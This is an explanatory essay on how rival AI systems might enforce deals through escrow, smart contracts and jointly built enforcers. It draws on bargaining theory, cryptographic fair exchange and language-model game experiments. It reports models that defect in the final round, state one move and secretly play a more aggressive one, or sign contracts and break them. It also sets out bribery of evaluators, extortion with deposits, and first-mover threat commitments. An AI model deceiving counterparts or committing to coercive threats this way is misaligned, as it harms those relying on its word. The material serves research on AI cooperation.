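# Jointly built enforcers, escrow and smart contracts for deals between AIs

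## Why would two AIs need help to keep a deal?

A commitment problem arises when two parties both prefer a deal to no deal, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. Researchers who think about the future of AI have borrowed it because two AI systems with different goals could both gain from an agreement but have no higher authority to enforce it. Escrow, smart contracts and jointly built enforcers are three proposed ways to enforce such an agreement.

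No one has observed two rival advanced AIs making a deal of this kind, and the literature is mostly theory and scenarios. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share resources while neither knows which would otherwise dominate. In this scenario, AI-based commitments and third-party enforcement help keep the agreement in force. The existing evidence comes from blockchains, computer security and experiments in which language models play simple games for points.

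### A split that one side will outgrow

Two AIs, A and B, might both want the output of the same group of data centres, worth 100 units a year. Today they are equally strong. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of taking everything, but the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of the output. Each therefore expects 40 units a year from a fight, which is half of the remaining 80. An even split would give each 50, so both prefer it.

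Now suppose A is growing faster, and both know that from next year it would win a fight 80 percent of the time. Fighting would then be worth 64 units a year to A (80 percent of 80), so A would reject any smaller share and B could keep at most 36. A can promise today to stay at 50, and may even mean it, but from next year keeping the promise would give A 14 units a year less than fighting would, and nothing would penalize A for breaking it. B can foresee that waiting will leave it with at most 36 units a year, while attacking now, when the odds are even, gives it an expected 40. If B is patient enough, it attacks. A could try to prevent this by giving B the whole output in the first year. B would then get 60 units more than from fighting in that year but 4 fewer in every later year, so the losses would cancel the gain after fifteen more years. With discounting, B still attacks if it values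 a unit next year at more than about 94 percent of a unit today.

Both end up with an expected 40, although an even split that bound them both would have given each 50.

The arithmetic follows a model by Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, who was writing about states. Call the share that fighting destroys *d*, and the coming rise in A's chance of winning Δ. Very patient parties then fight whenever

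Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example the left side is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.2, so they fight. If A's chance were going to rise to only 70 percent, the left side would be 0.16 and peace would hold. In Powell's general version of the condition, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's fighting prospects improve from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. Here the prospects improve by 24, from 40 to 64, and the saving is 20.

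Powell built on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), whose model is harsher on the declining side. In Fearon's model, the rising party makes the demands and leaves the other only what a fight would bring, which with these numbers is 16 units a year instead of 36. Fearon also treats the losses from war as one-time, while Powell has war shrink the prize forever. Fearon's formula implies that almost any expected shift in power is enough to cause a war between extremely patient parties. This is somewhat worrying for AIs, which might plan much further ahead than governments do.

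Better information would not help A and B, because neither is mistaken about anything. B knows exactly what A wants and does not even expect A to attack. B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, as Fearon says of states. Better information might help with another route to war that Fearon describes, in which each side hides its strength or resolve and has reasons to lie about it.

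One objection is that A could agree to grow more slowly, or give B some of the new capacity. Fearon himself allows for this, and Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) goes further, with a model in which shifts in power never lead to war if the parties can negotiate over whatever makes them powerful. States have done something similar with demilitarised zones. Between AIs, this seems most promising for things B can count, such as chips and buildings. But an AI's strength may also lie in its software, which B cannot easily inspect from outside, and a promise not to improve that software would itself need enforcing.

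### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study the temptation to break a deal in a simpler setting with no growth. Each party chooses once whether to keep the deal or break it ("defect"), without knowing what the other will do. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

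These are the payoffs used in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous computer tournaments. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives the two conditions that make the game a dilemma. The payoffs must be ordered 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, and 5 + 0 must be less than twice 3, since otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns cheating each other. If B keeps the deal, A gets 5 by breaching and 3 by keeping it. If B breaches, A gets 1 by breaching and 0 by keeping it. So A breaches whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

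Language models play it this way, at least when told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma (with slightly different numbers) and three related games. In a single round with no outside help, the newer models nearly always breached. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, kept the deal about half the time, except in the game about contributing to a common pot, where it mostly contributed nothing.

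### Why courts and reputation may fall short

People who distrust each other can still sign contracts because a court can make the loser pay. That works for AIs as long as a court can find someone to hold responsible and take something from them. The law article *How to Count AIs* explains that finding someone is hard because AIs have no bodies, they can copy, split and merge, and what looks like a single agent is often several. Tying each action to a human owner would cover much of ordinary commerce, but it would do little about an AI that acts for itself or one strong enough to ignore a judgment. Rival states also have no court that can compel either of them.

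Reputation can enforce a deal without a court. If A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will stop cooperating for good after the first breach, a player who breaches gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Neither gains by breaching as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, trace the human sense of honour to such repeated dealing. They argue that an AI could do all the relevant calculation without acquiring that sense, in which case it would keep promises only while it benefited from doing so.

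The calculation fails when a breach can end the relationship. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of a long future side by side does not deter either of them, because the victim could not retaliate.

A milder version of the problem appears whenever the stakes grow over time. Suppose nine small deals precede one deal a hundred times as large. An AI that plans to break the tenth deal has every reason to keep the first nine, so its record before the tenth will be identical to that of an AI that will keep all ten. The parties can sometimes avoid this by splitting a large deal into many small ones, though that is hard when the prize is a lasting advantage over everyone else.

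Some models behave this way in experiments. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and told them how many rounds there would be. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first of ten rounds, more than half of the time through the ninth, and never in the tenth. In that last round, the written reasoning of the Gemini 3 models shifted from "trust" and "reputation" to defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, well above the 10 to 20 percent typical of human subjects, though Affonso cannot rule out that it doesn't apply end-of-game reasoning to such choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, found a similar split between developers.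 When each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, Google's model always defected and OpenAI's always cooperated.

Higher stakes can have the same effect as a final round. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model announced a move, then secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. When the stakes were low, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced. These were 21 role-played games with no real deal to break, and a model may act differently when it believes the consequences are real.

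Some models seem disposed to cooperate even when it no longer benefits them, which might offer a basis for deals, but it is hard to know whether that disposition will last. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8 to 57 percent across generations. One version's good record may therefore not predict how the next will behave.

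### Three families of remedy

Without a court or a reputation worth protecting, two AIs have to change the consequences of breaking a deal. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or causes a loss. They call the commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. According to *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), advanced AIs might be capable of credible commitments that humans cannot make. Hammond and colleagues warn that an AI that can bind itself to a promise can probably also bind itself to a threat, which makes extortion easier.

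The simplest remedy is escrow, in which the parties put assets out of both their reach until stated conditions are met. Often each side places a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the terms. Somebody or something still has to decide when to release the assets, and a smart contract leaves that decision to code. It is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met. The program has no direct access to facts outside the blockchain, so it relies on an oracle, a source that supplies them. The third remedy is another AI system, which might interpret vague terms and act in situations that nobody foresaw. Neither party would trust a system that its rival had built alone, so proposals of this type usually have the two build it jointly, agreeing on a design and each watching the construction.

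*CoopEval* gives a first hint of how much such arrangements could help. Tewolde and colleagues scored outcomes on a scale from 0 percent, where everyone breached, to 100 percent, where everyone cooperated. The models scored 7 percent without help, 23 percent when they could see detailed histories of their partners' past conduct, and 59 percent when they played the same partner repeatedly. They scored 70 percent with a mediator, a third party that makes the moves of every player who delegates to it, and 80 percent with contracts that moved points between players according to what each had done. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules themselves and voted on them, but the software running the experiment carried out every payment and every mediator's move, and no model could refuse. The results suggest that present-day models will often accept and use binding terms when these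 are on offer. They don't show how two AIs could get binding terms in the first place, because the experiment supplied the enforcement.

### Judging, punishing and replacing

A third system could act as an arbitrator or an enforcer. An arbitrator judges whether a promise is sincere or whether a party kept it, but has no power to punish. An enforcer makes it impossible to break the deal or makes a party worse off for breaking it. An enforcer need not be intelligent; a time lock is one example.

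An arbitrator that can only issue rulings would do little for A and B. Both already know that A will want 64 units next year, and A would keep them even if the arbitrator ruled against it. Powell makes the same point about firms that take a contract dispute to arbitration to save on legal fees, which is worth doing only if the loser cannot ignore the ruling. An arbitrator would help more if A were a system that keeps its word even at a loss, and the arbitrator could confirm this by examining how A works. B would then have reason to believe A's promise, but would still have to worry that A might later modify itself or build a successor that had promised nothing.

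A gains 14 units a year by dropping the even split, so an enforcer for the same deal must be able to make A lose more than that each year. It must still be able to do so next year, when A is stronger. If A can overpower the enforcer by then, B is back to relying on A's promise.

The most drastic proposal is staged replacement, in which both sides swap their own systems for copies of an enforcer they have built together. They do this step by step so that neither is ever defenceless against a rival that has kept its old systems. Once the swap is complete, the original parties no longer exist, so there is no A left that would rather have 64 than 50. Everything the two owned then depends on the shared design, and a flaw that both missed would affect all of it.

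## How does escrow make it pay to keep a promise?

A deposit in escrow gives A something to lose by breaking its promise. A and B then have to trust whoever holds the deposit and whoever decides what happens to it, but not each other. The deposit has to be worth more than what A could gain by cheating, and the amount needed depends on how often the judge of A's conduct makes mistakes.

### Working out the deposit

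Suppose A would gain G by breaking the deal and has placed a deposit D in escrow. If A breaches, it loses the deposit with probability p, which is below 1 because some breaches go unnoticed. If A keeps the deal, it still loses the deposit with probability q, because the judge sometimes finds against an honest party. Breaching is therefore worth G − pD to A on average, while keeping the deal costs it qD. As long as p is greater than q, breach does not pay when

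G − pD ≤ −qD, which rearranges to D ≥ G/(p − q).

If a party would gain 20 by breaking its promise, and the judge catches 80 percent of breaches but has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a breach when the promise was kept, the deposit must be at least 20/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 26.7. With a perfect judge, 20 would be enough.

An honest A has a 5 percent chance of losing its deposit of 26.7, an average loss of about 1.3. A should therefore accept a deal that would bring it 5 units more than no deal, but refuse one that would bring only 1 more, even if both sides intend to keep their word. In general, escrow is not worth using when this average loss, qG/(p − q), is larger than what an honest party gains from the deal. The loss rises quickly as the judge gets worse. With a 40 percent chance of a wrongful finding, the deposit rises to 50 and an honest party loses 20 on average, as much as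 a breach would bring. If an honest party is as likely as a cheat to lose its deposit, no deposit will help.

The formula assumes that A keeps its gain from cheating. If the judge can also take the gain back, A profits only from breaches that go unnoticed, and a deposit of about 5.3 is enough. This is a good reason to put the traded goods themselves in escrow where possible.

Someone also has to decide where a forfeited deposit goes. Paying it to B compensates B for the breach, but B could then gain the 26.7 deposit by accusing A falsely. Destroying it removes that incentive but leaves B uncompensated if A cheats. Either way, A cannot use the deposit while it is in escrow. If A could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on it, each year in escrow costs A another 1.3.

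### Who holds it

In the simplest arrangement, a neutral party holds the deposit and has full control of it. This is also the easiest arrangement to abuse, because the holder can keep everything.

Splitting the keys reduces this risk. A, B and a third party each get one cryptographic key, and the assets move only when two of the three sign, so none of them can take the assets alone. If the deal goes well, A and B sign together and the third party does nothing. If they disagree, the third party signs with whichever side it thinks is right.

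It can still take them with help. If A has deposited 26.7 and B would receive that sum after a false finding, B could offer the third keyholder a bribe of up to 26.7. Some payment systems for AI agents already face a version of this problem, because another agent, called an evaluator, checks the work before escrow pays out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of commerce between AI agents, lists four ways to attack the evaluator. A seller could bribe it or secretly run it. An attacker could fill the pool of candidate evaluators with fake identities, or insert its own evaluator while the system is still assigning one. In the formula, an evaluator that approves bad work lowers p, and one that rejects good work raises q. Either change requires a larger deposit, which makes a larger bribe worth offering.

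If both sides might cheat, both must make a deposit, each based on what it would gain by breaking the deal. But sometimes one deposit is enough. In the data-centre example, B attacks only because it cannot rely on the even split. If A's deposit makes the split believable, B prefers peace and doesn't have to make a deposit.

The parties can also shrink the deposit by trading in instalments. If ten steps each put 2 units at risk instead of one step risking 20, a deposit of about 2.7 is enough at any moment, so A doesn't have to lock up a large sum. But if the judge rules on every step with the same error rates, ten chances of losing 2.7 by mistake still cost an honest party 1.3 in total on average.

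Trading in instalments works only if the goods can be divided. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of methods for trading electronic items, points out that the parts must have nearly equal value and that smaller parts mean more messages. Computing time is easy to divide this way, but a secret often is not, because half of it may be worthless or may be enough to guess the rest.

Cryptographers have tried to get around this by having two parties swap secret keys one bit at a time. If one side stops, the other can find the missing bits by trying every combination. As Pagnia and colleagues note, this works only if both have about the same computing power. Suppose A has a thousand times as much as B. A search that takes A one day would take B almost three years, so A can stop early and have B's key years before B has A's. Two AIs with very different computing power could not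 safely trade this way.

### Why a fair swap needs a third party

Instalments limit the loss from cheating but do not remove it, and two parties cannot remove it by themselves. Suppose A and B want to swap two digital files. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls the exchange fair if each ends up with the file it expected, or neither learns anything about the other's file, a definition it takes from the computer scientist N. Asokan. The paper reports that Pagnia and Gärtner proved in 1999 that a fair exchange is impossible without a third party.

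Pagnia and colleagues trace the argument to Even and Yacobi in 1980. If some procedure guaranteed a fair swap, there would be a round in which A first had enough of B's file to use it. B does not trust A, so B would take part in that round only if it already had enough of A's file to use. But then B could have stopped before that round and left A without a usable file, so the procedure would not be fair after all.

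Faster or more reliable communication does not solve the problem. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even in networks where messages arrive within a known time, a fair exchange needs some participant that all the others trust from the start.

The proof concerns guarantees, so both sides may still finish a deal because it is in their interest. Deposits create that incentive, but a third party has to hold them. A secure chip inside each party's device could apply the rules instead of a person or company, or the computers that maintain a blockchain could do it together, as *Fair Exchange in the blockchain* (2023) proposes.

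In the most direct design, A and B both send their files to the third party, which checks them and passes them on. The third party then has to work on every trade. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner published a design in 1998 in which it acts only if someone cheats or a system crashes. Pagnia and colleagues describe a related procedure for a sale, which runs as follows when A is the seller:

1. A encrypts the file with a random key, then encrypts that key so that only the third party can read it. A sends both to B with a signed description of the deal.
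2. B pays.
3. A sends B the key, and B opens the file.

If A takes the money and sends no key, B brings the encrypted key and the payment details to the third party, which decrypts the key and gives it to B. If the file is the wrong one, A's signature proves that A cheated, and the third party can cancel the payment where the payment system allows it. The same proof would justify making A forfeit a deposit. With evidence this clear, p would be close to 1 and q close to 0, so the deposit would need to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating.

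Escrow depends on the third party being able to check what A promised. It can easily confirm a digital signature or compare a file with a known original. Pagnia and colleagues give "high performance" as an example of a promise too vague to check formally, and many terms that rival AIs would care about, such as a promise not to prepare an attack, seem at least as hard to check. The cost of a dispute also matters. If a ruling costs B 3 units and the file is worth 2, B will let A get away with cheating. *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022) criticises earlier work on fair exchange for ignoring the cost of involving the third party.

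*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares a neutral trader with a penalty for breach in a simulated market of 18 agents. All the agents ran the language model DeepSeek-V3 with instructions to maximise their own points. Each could produce one of three goods and scored points only by consuming the other two. An agent could accept a trading partner's goods and deliver nothing in return.

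In one version of the market, agents could sign contracts under which anyone who broke the deal forfeited a fixed 6 points to the victim. A traded unit was worth 3 points to the agent that consumed it, so the penalty outweighed the gain from stealing one unit but not three. In another version, agents could delegate a trade to a neutral mediator that either made both sides deliver or cancelled the exchange. The mediator performed best of the eight arrangements Ng and Shen compared. They then rewrote the instructions of hostile agents six times to make them better at disrupting the mediated market. The most effective attack cut the honest agents' points by 13.3 percent, but trade continued.

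The result fits the theory, since an agent has little to gain from cheating when a mediator controls both deliveries. But as in *CoopEval*, the software enforced the deals, so no agent could bribe the mediator or break into it, a protection that real escrow lacks.

### Hostages

Rulers once secured treaties by handing over family members as hostages. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining between nuclear powers, used hostages to model how enemies can make promises that no court will enforce. Oliver Williamson applied the idea to companies in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to build a specialised factory for one customer, because the factory loses most of its value if the customer leaves. The customer can reassure the supplier by pledging something it forfeits if it cancels.

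Williamson worried that the supplier might then prefer to keep the pledge. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it. In his example, a king with two daughters he loves equally should send the one the other side is less tempted to keep. Money is a poor hostage because everyone values it. An AI might do better to pledge the only readable copy of its private records, if it relies on them and its rival has no use for them.

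Even a holder that does not want the deposit can use it for extortion. It can threaten to destroy the deposit unless A pays, even if A has kept every term of the deal. If A values the deposit at 26.7, A may be willing to pay almost that much. The risk also weakens the deposit as a deterrent, because a deposit that A expects to lose whatever it does gives A no reason to keep the deal.

The counterparty can do the same when there are only two keys and both sides must sign to release anything. B can refuse to sign until A offers it a larger share. A can refuse as well, but the side that would be hurt less by losing its own deposit has the advantage. Giving a third party a key helps because A and the third party can then release the deposit without B. An automatic return date also helps, though the deposit stops deterring A once it is returned.

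### What an AI could deposit

A deposit deters an AI only if the AI, or whoever controls its decisions, cares about losing it. An agent that pledges its owner's money may not care if that money is lost. Deterrence then depends on the owner, who can shut the agent down or change its instructions.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) notes that today's AI agents have no legal identity of their own and depend on humans to own assets and receive payments. Xu proposes that agents hold cryptocurrency directly, which they could then pledge. Agents that start with nothing could instead pledge their reputation, as a public score that falls when they default. However, a reputation is worth only the future business it brings, and an agent that can start again under a new name loses very little by defaulting.

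Some designs already exist for ordinary commerce. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) observes that people who hire an AI agent usually pay in advance and bear the loss if the agent fails. It proposes an open standard that sets out when escrow locks and releases payment, what collateral the service must post, and how a customer claims compensation. This could make small transactions safer, but most of them are still made on behalf of a human customer or company.

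Computing time may be closer to what an advanced AI would value for itself. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit AI chip hours or credits for running models, and lose them if they violate a contract, but it leaves the detailed mechanism to later work. Computing time cannot be stored, so any hour a chip sits idle in escrow is lost to everyone. A would instead have to pledge a claim on future hours, and the owner of the chips would have to honour it.

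*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative ideas is to pledge a large number of American AI chips by housing them in a foreign jurisdiction. The United States would use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment.

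Holding chips in escrow abroad addresses a problem that affects any long-lasting promise. If A gets its deposit back after five years, it can wait until then and breach. But if A can neither recover the deposit nor use it, the deposit is already lost and gives A no reason to keep the promise. Chips abroad can stay in escrow indefinitely because A continues to benefit from them. In the data-centre example, A would gain 14 units a year by abandoning the even split. If the host never made mistakes, chips that gave A more than 14 units of use a year would be enough to deter A from doing so.

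Digital goods are harder to pledge because A can copy them. If A gives a holder the key to a digital wallet, A can keep a copy and empty the wallet first. A has to move the money to a wallet whose keys are split so that A cannot open it alone.

The same problem applies to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does. If A hands over a copy of its weights, it can still run the original. To deprive A of them, the holder would need the only copy, and B would need proof that no others exist. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty in verifying that a country has no secret AI systems, which might require tracking large amounts of its computing power.

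A copy of the weights could still serve as a hostage if A wants to keep them secret. The holder could threaten to give the copy to B if A broke the deal. A would risk its secrecy, and perhaps its lead, but could still use the model. However, the holder has no convincing way to return the deposit, because A cannot tell whether it kept another copy. A would be exposed to extortion for as long as the weights remained valuable.

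### When a breach would win everything

All of these deposits work only if the holder can punish A after a breach. Patell and Guest warn that a country with powerful enough AI might take its deposit back by force, using the same capabilities it uses to attack its rival. In the formula, p falls as A gets stronger.

The data-centre example shows how fast the required deposit grows. Suppose A's chips are in B's territory and give A *u* units of use a year. If A keeps the even split, it gets 50 + *u*. If it fights and wins, it gets the 80 units of output that survive the war and recovers its chips, for a total of 80 + *u*. If it loses, it gets nothing. With a chance *w* of winning, A keeps the deal only if

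50 + *u* ≥ *w*(80 + *u*), or *u* ≥ (80*w* − 50)/(1 − *w*).

| A's chance of winning | Yearly gain from fighting, ignoring the deposit | Yearly use the deposit must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 70 |
| 90% | 22 | 220 |
| 99% | 29.2 | 2,920 |

The data centres they are fighting over produce only 100 units a year. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would have to pledge chips worth more than twice the whole prize, and at 100 percent no amount would be enough.

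Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it notices an attack. Then A would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same moment. If the holder succeeded nine times out of ten, chips worth about 33 units a year could deter A even if it were certain to win. They also argue that a smaller deposit might be enough if the rival is unsure whether total victory is possible, since the rival needs only enough reassurance not to attack first.

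But destroying the chips punishes A only if A still needs them. Patell and Guest point out that resources that look very valuable today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. They suggest pledging things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the deposit as the economy grows. Neither would restrain an AI that did not care about artefacts and could take back or replace everything else it had pledged, and no deposit would deter a party that could gain everything, including the escrow, by breaking the deal.

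## What can a smart contract enforce on its own?

A smart contract can hold a deposit without relying on a person or company that might keep the money or take a bribe. It can enforce a deal by itself when the blockchain records everything the deal depends on, such as who paid what, to whom and when. For anything else it needs an oracle to supply the facts, and a dishonest or mistaken oracle can make the contract pay the wrong party even if the code is correct.

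The computer scientist Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s. His simplest example was a vending machine, which gives a drink to anyone who inserts the right coins and needs no shopkeeper to approve the sale. Ethereum, a blockchain that launched in 2015, made the idea practical by letting anyone publish smart contracts as programs on a shared ledger.

### How the code holds and moves assets

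An ordinary blockchain account has a private key, and whoever knows the key can spend what is in the account. A smart contract has an account too, but no key, so only the program's own rules can move its assets. A deal between A and B on Ethereum works roughly like this:

1. One of them publishes the program, and the network gives it an address.
2. Both read the code, check that it matches their deal and send their deposits to that address.
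3. Once A has met the terms, it sends the program a request to return its deposit, along with a small fee. The program does nothing until someone sends it a request.
4. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the program on the request and compare results. If A has met the condition, they update the ledger to show that the deposit belongs to A again. Otherwise they reject the request.

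B cannot stop the payment if it changes its mind, because it has no key to the account and the other computers would ignore any change it made to its own copy of the ledger. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) points out that even the programmer loses control of the code after publishing it. The exception is a program that gives someone the power to pause or replace it. The parties have reason to check the code beforehand for such a power, and also for mistakes, which bind them as firmly as the terms they intended and which a capable AI may look for.

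B could still try to keep A's request off the ledger, but it would need help from the operators of a large share of the computers that maintain it. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) describes a way to recruit them. In its game-theoretic model, someone posts a smart contract that invites the other operators to join a coalition against the blockchain, and once the invitation is public, joining is the rational choice for each of them. A smart contract is therefore unstoppable only while most of the network has no stronger incentive to block it.

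### Swapping two assets

Suppose A owns coins on one blockchain, B owns tokens on another, and they want to trade. A program on one blockchain can't access the other, so no single program can hold both assets. A and B can instead use two programs, one on each blockchain, linked by a hash, which is a short value that anyone with a secret can compute from it but that can't be used to work out the secret.

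1. A invents a long random secret and computes its hash.
2. A locks its coins in a program on the first blockchain. The program pays them to B if B presents the secret within 48 hours. After that, A can take them back.
3. B checks A's program, copies the hash and locks its tokens in a program on the second blockchain. This one pays A if A presents the secret before the first 24 hours are up. After that, B can take the tokens back.
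4. A presents the secret and collects the tokens, which makes the secret public.
5. B reads the secret on the second blockchain and uses it on the first to collect the coins.

If B never locks its tokens, A waits 48 hours and recovers its coins. If A abandons the deal after B has locked the tokens, B recovers them after 24 hours and A recovers its coins a day later. Either way, each side loses only some time and the fees.

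The two deadlines have to be different so that B still has a full day to use the secret if A waits until the last minute to collect. With equal deadlines, A could present the secret in the final seconds, take the tokens, and then take back its own coins before B could use the secret. Even with different deadlines, B can lose its tokens and get nothing in return if it goes offline for that day or if someone keeps its request off the ledger, because the program cannot detect why B missed the deadline.

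The swap also gives A a free option. Suppose each side's assets are worth 100 at the start, and by the deadline B's tokens will be worth either 120 or 80 with equal odds. A completes the swap if they are worth 120 and walks away if they are worth 80, so A gains 10 on average at B's expense. B could charge a fee of 10 in advance, or require a deposit of at least 20 that A forfeits by walking away.

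This is consistent with the proof that a fair exchange needs a third party, because the two networks are the third party, and both A and B have to trust them. The method also depends on the program being able to return what is exchanged, which it can do with coins but not with a trade secret that B has already read.

### Blockchains as commitment devices for AI

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that blockchains could supply the binding promises that research on cooperation between AIs usually takes for granted. Many studies assume a trusted mediator, or that each agent can prove which program it is running. Blockchains already bind competing programs written by strangers, with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Sun and colleagues therefore want researchers to use them to test whether cooperation survives when agents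 have real reasons to cheat. Several of these researchers worked for the Ethereum Foundation or for Flashbots, a company that studies how blockchains order transactions, so they had a stake in the technology.

A smart contract can penalize an agent for breaking a deal, but it can't make the agent take the penalty into account. In Flashbots' *FRP-38*, an early experiment, agents running Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games with the option of binding themselves. They used this option to reach better outcomes in simple games, but results varied in more complex ones. In a game about harvesting apples, GPT-4 agents several times signed contracts that restricted harvesting, then harvested anyway and paid the penalty.

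Sun and colleagues report mostly warnings from real blockchains. Transactions on many blockchains are visible before they take effect, and the producer of the next block chooses their order. Suppose the price of a token is 1.00 and B sends an order to buy at any price up to 1.10. The producer can buy first, which pushes the price up, let B buy at close to 1.10, and then sell at a profit. B gets what its order allowed, so nobody has broken a rule. Such profits are called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

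The hash-locked swap avoids the simplest version of this problem because the first program pays only B and the second pays only A. If the programs paid anyone who presented the secret, a trader could copy the secret from A's pending request and get its own request processed first.

Sun and colleagues expect AI agents to discover similar tricks. An agent could flood the network so that a rival's commitment arrives too late, or feed false information into a contract, which would then carry out its terms as written. A mediator that can simulate the agents it serves could work out their best moves and act just ahead of them. Sun and colleagues also doubt that fines are enough when a single breach can be extremely profitable, and cite an incident in which someone exploited lopsided payoffs to cause a $20 million loss. The alternative is to prove mathematically that an agent ran the model it claimed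 to run. In 2023, such proofs made the running time 10 to 20 times longer even for a model of GPT-2's size, which was tiny by that year's standards.

### The advantage of committing first

A smart contract can change what the other side does before anyone makes a payment. Suppose A and B face the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both breach, and both moves are payments on a blockchain. A publishes a contract that keeps the deal if B's contract keeps it and breaches otherwise. B now chooses between 3 and 1, so it cooperates. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) shows that conditional promises like this can support, in a single round, better outcomes that would otherwise take a long relationship. In some games, such as funding a public good, a player can make the promise without risk to itself.

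But A could publish a greedier contract. If B always keeps the deal, A will keep it only 40 percent of the time, as decided by a random draw. If B doesn't, A will always breach. By accepting, B gets 3 in 40 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.2. By refusing, it gets 1. So B accepts, and A averages 4.2, taking nearly all of the gain from cooperation. Sun and colleagues point to experiments in which learning agents similarly proposed contracts that left the others with almost nothing.

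Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, treat publishing a contract as a move that removes some of a player's own later options. They point out that the chance to go first can never be a disadvantage, since a player can always publish an empty contract that commits it to nothing, but it can be very bad for the other player. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, B has a coin and A can start a nuclear war that would destroy them both. Normally B keeps the coin, because A would never carry out the threat. But if A can first commit to a machine that will start the war unless B hands over the coin, B hands it over.

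If B could commit before A, it would promise never to pay, and A's threat would be pointless. Two AIs with access to such contracts might therefore race to commit, and if each published its threat before seeing the other's, the contracts could carry out both threats. On a blockchain, the race also gives power to whoever orders the transactions, since they can decide which commitment came first.

Even a contract that only protects a sale can be open to this kind of attack. In one design that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse, the seller publishes the hash of a digital file and both sides make deposits. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract recomputes the hash, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit. Say the file is worth 30 to the buyer, the price is 10 and the buyer's deposit is 15. The seller commits to sending the right file only if the buyer has committed to disputing the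 delivery. If the buyer gives in, it loses its deposit because the file was right, but it still comes out 5 ahead, which is better than getting no file. Without the threat, it would have come out 20 ahead.

The attack works only if the buyer can bind itself too, because otherwise the seller has to send the file before it knows what the buyer will do. The seller earns the same 10 either way, so it has a reason to attack only if it values harming the buyer in itself. That motive may be unusual in ordinary sales, but less so between rivals. A second design resists the attack by sending disputes to an oracle that is sometimes wrong, so a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it.

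A first mover can also organise a group against an outsider. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, consider three bidders who want one of two identical slots and value it at, say, 10, 12 and 15. Normally the top two each pay just over 10, which leaves them about 2 and 5 better off. Suppose the top bidder instead commits to offering almost nothing if the other two commit to offering even less, and to bidding normally if they refuse. If they agree, the top bidder gets one slot almost free and the other two draw lots for the second. The lottery raises the middle bidder's expected gain from about 2 to 6 and the lowest bidder's from nothing to 5, so both agree, and the seller loses nearly all its revenue. Ethereum sells block space by a similar auction, and in theory the attack works there when the network is not too busy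 and the bidders value the space about equally.

These attacks are mostly theoretical. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) assumes that the attacker commits first, and it leaves open what would happen if everyone could commit. When two parties can see all of each other's moves, a fast algorithm can check whether a deal is safe from such attacks, but Landis and Schwartzbach show that the problem is intractable in general for larger groups. Two AIs could reasonably run that check before signing. They would also do well to agree on a single contract that takes effect only when both have signed, and to ignore any commitment the other published beforehand. Ignoring it would require them to be somewhat stubborn themselves.

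### Oracles and AI judges

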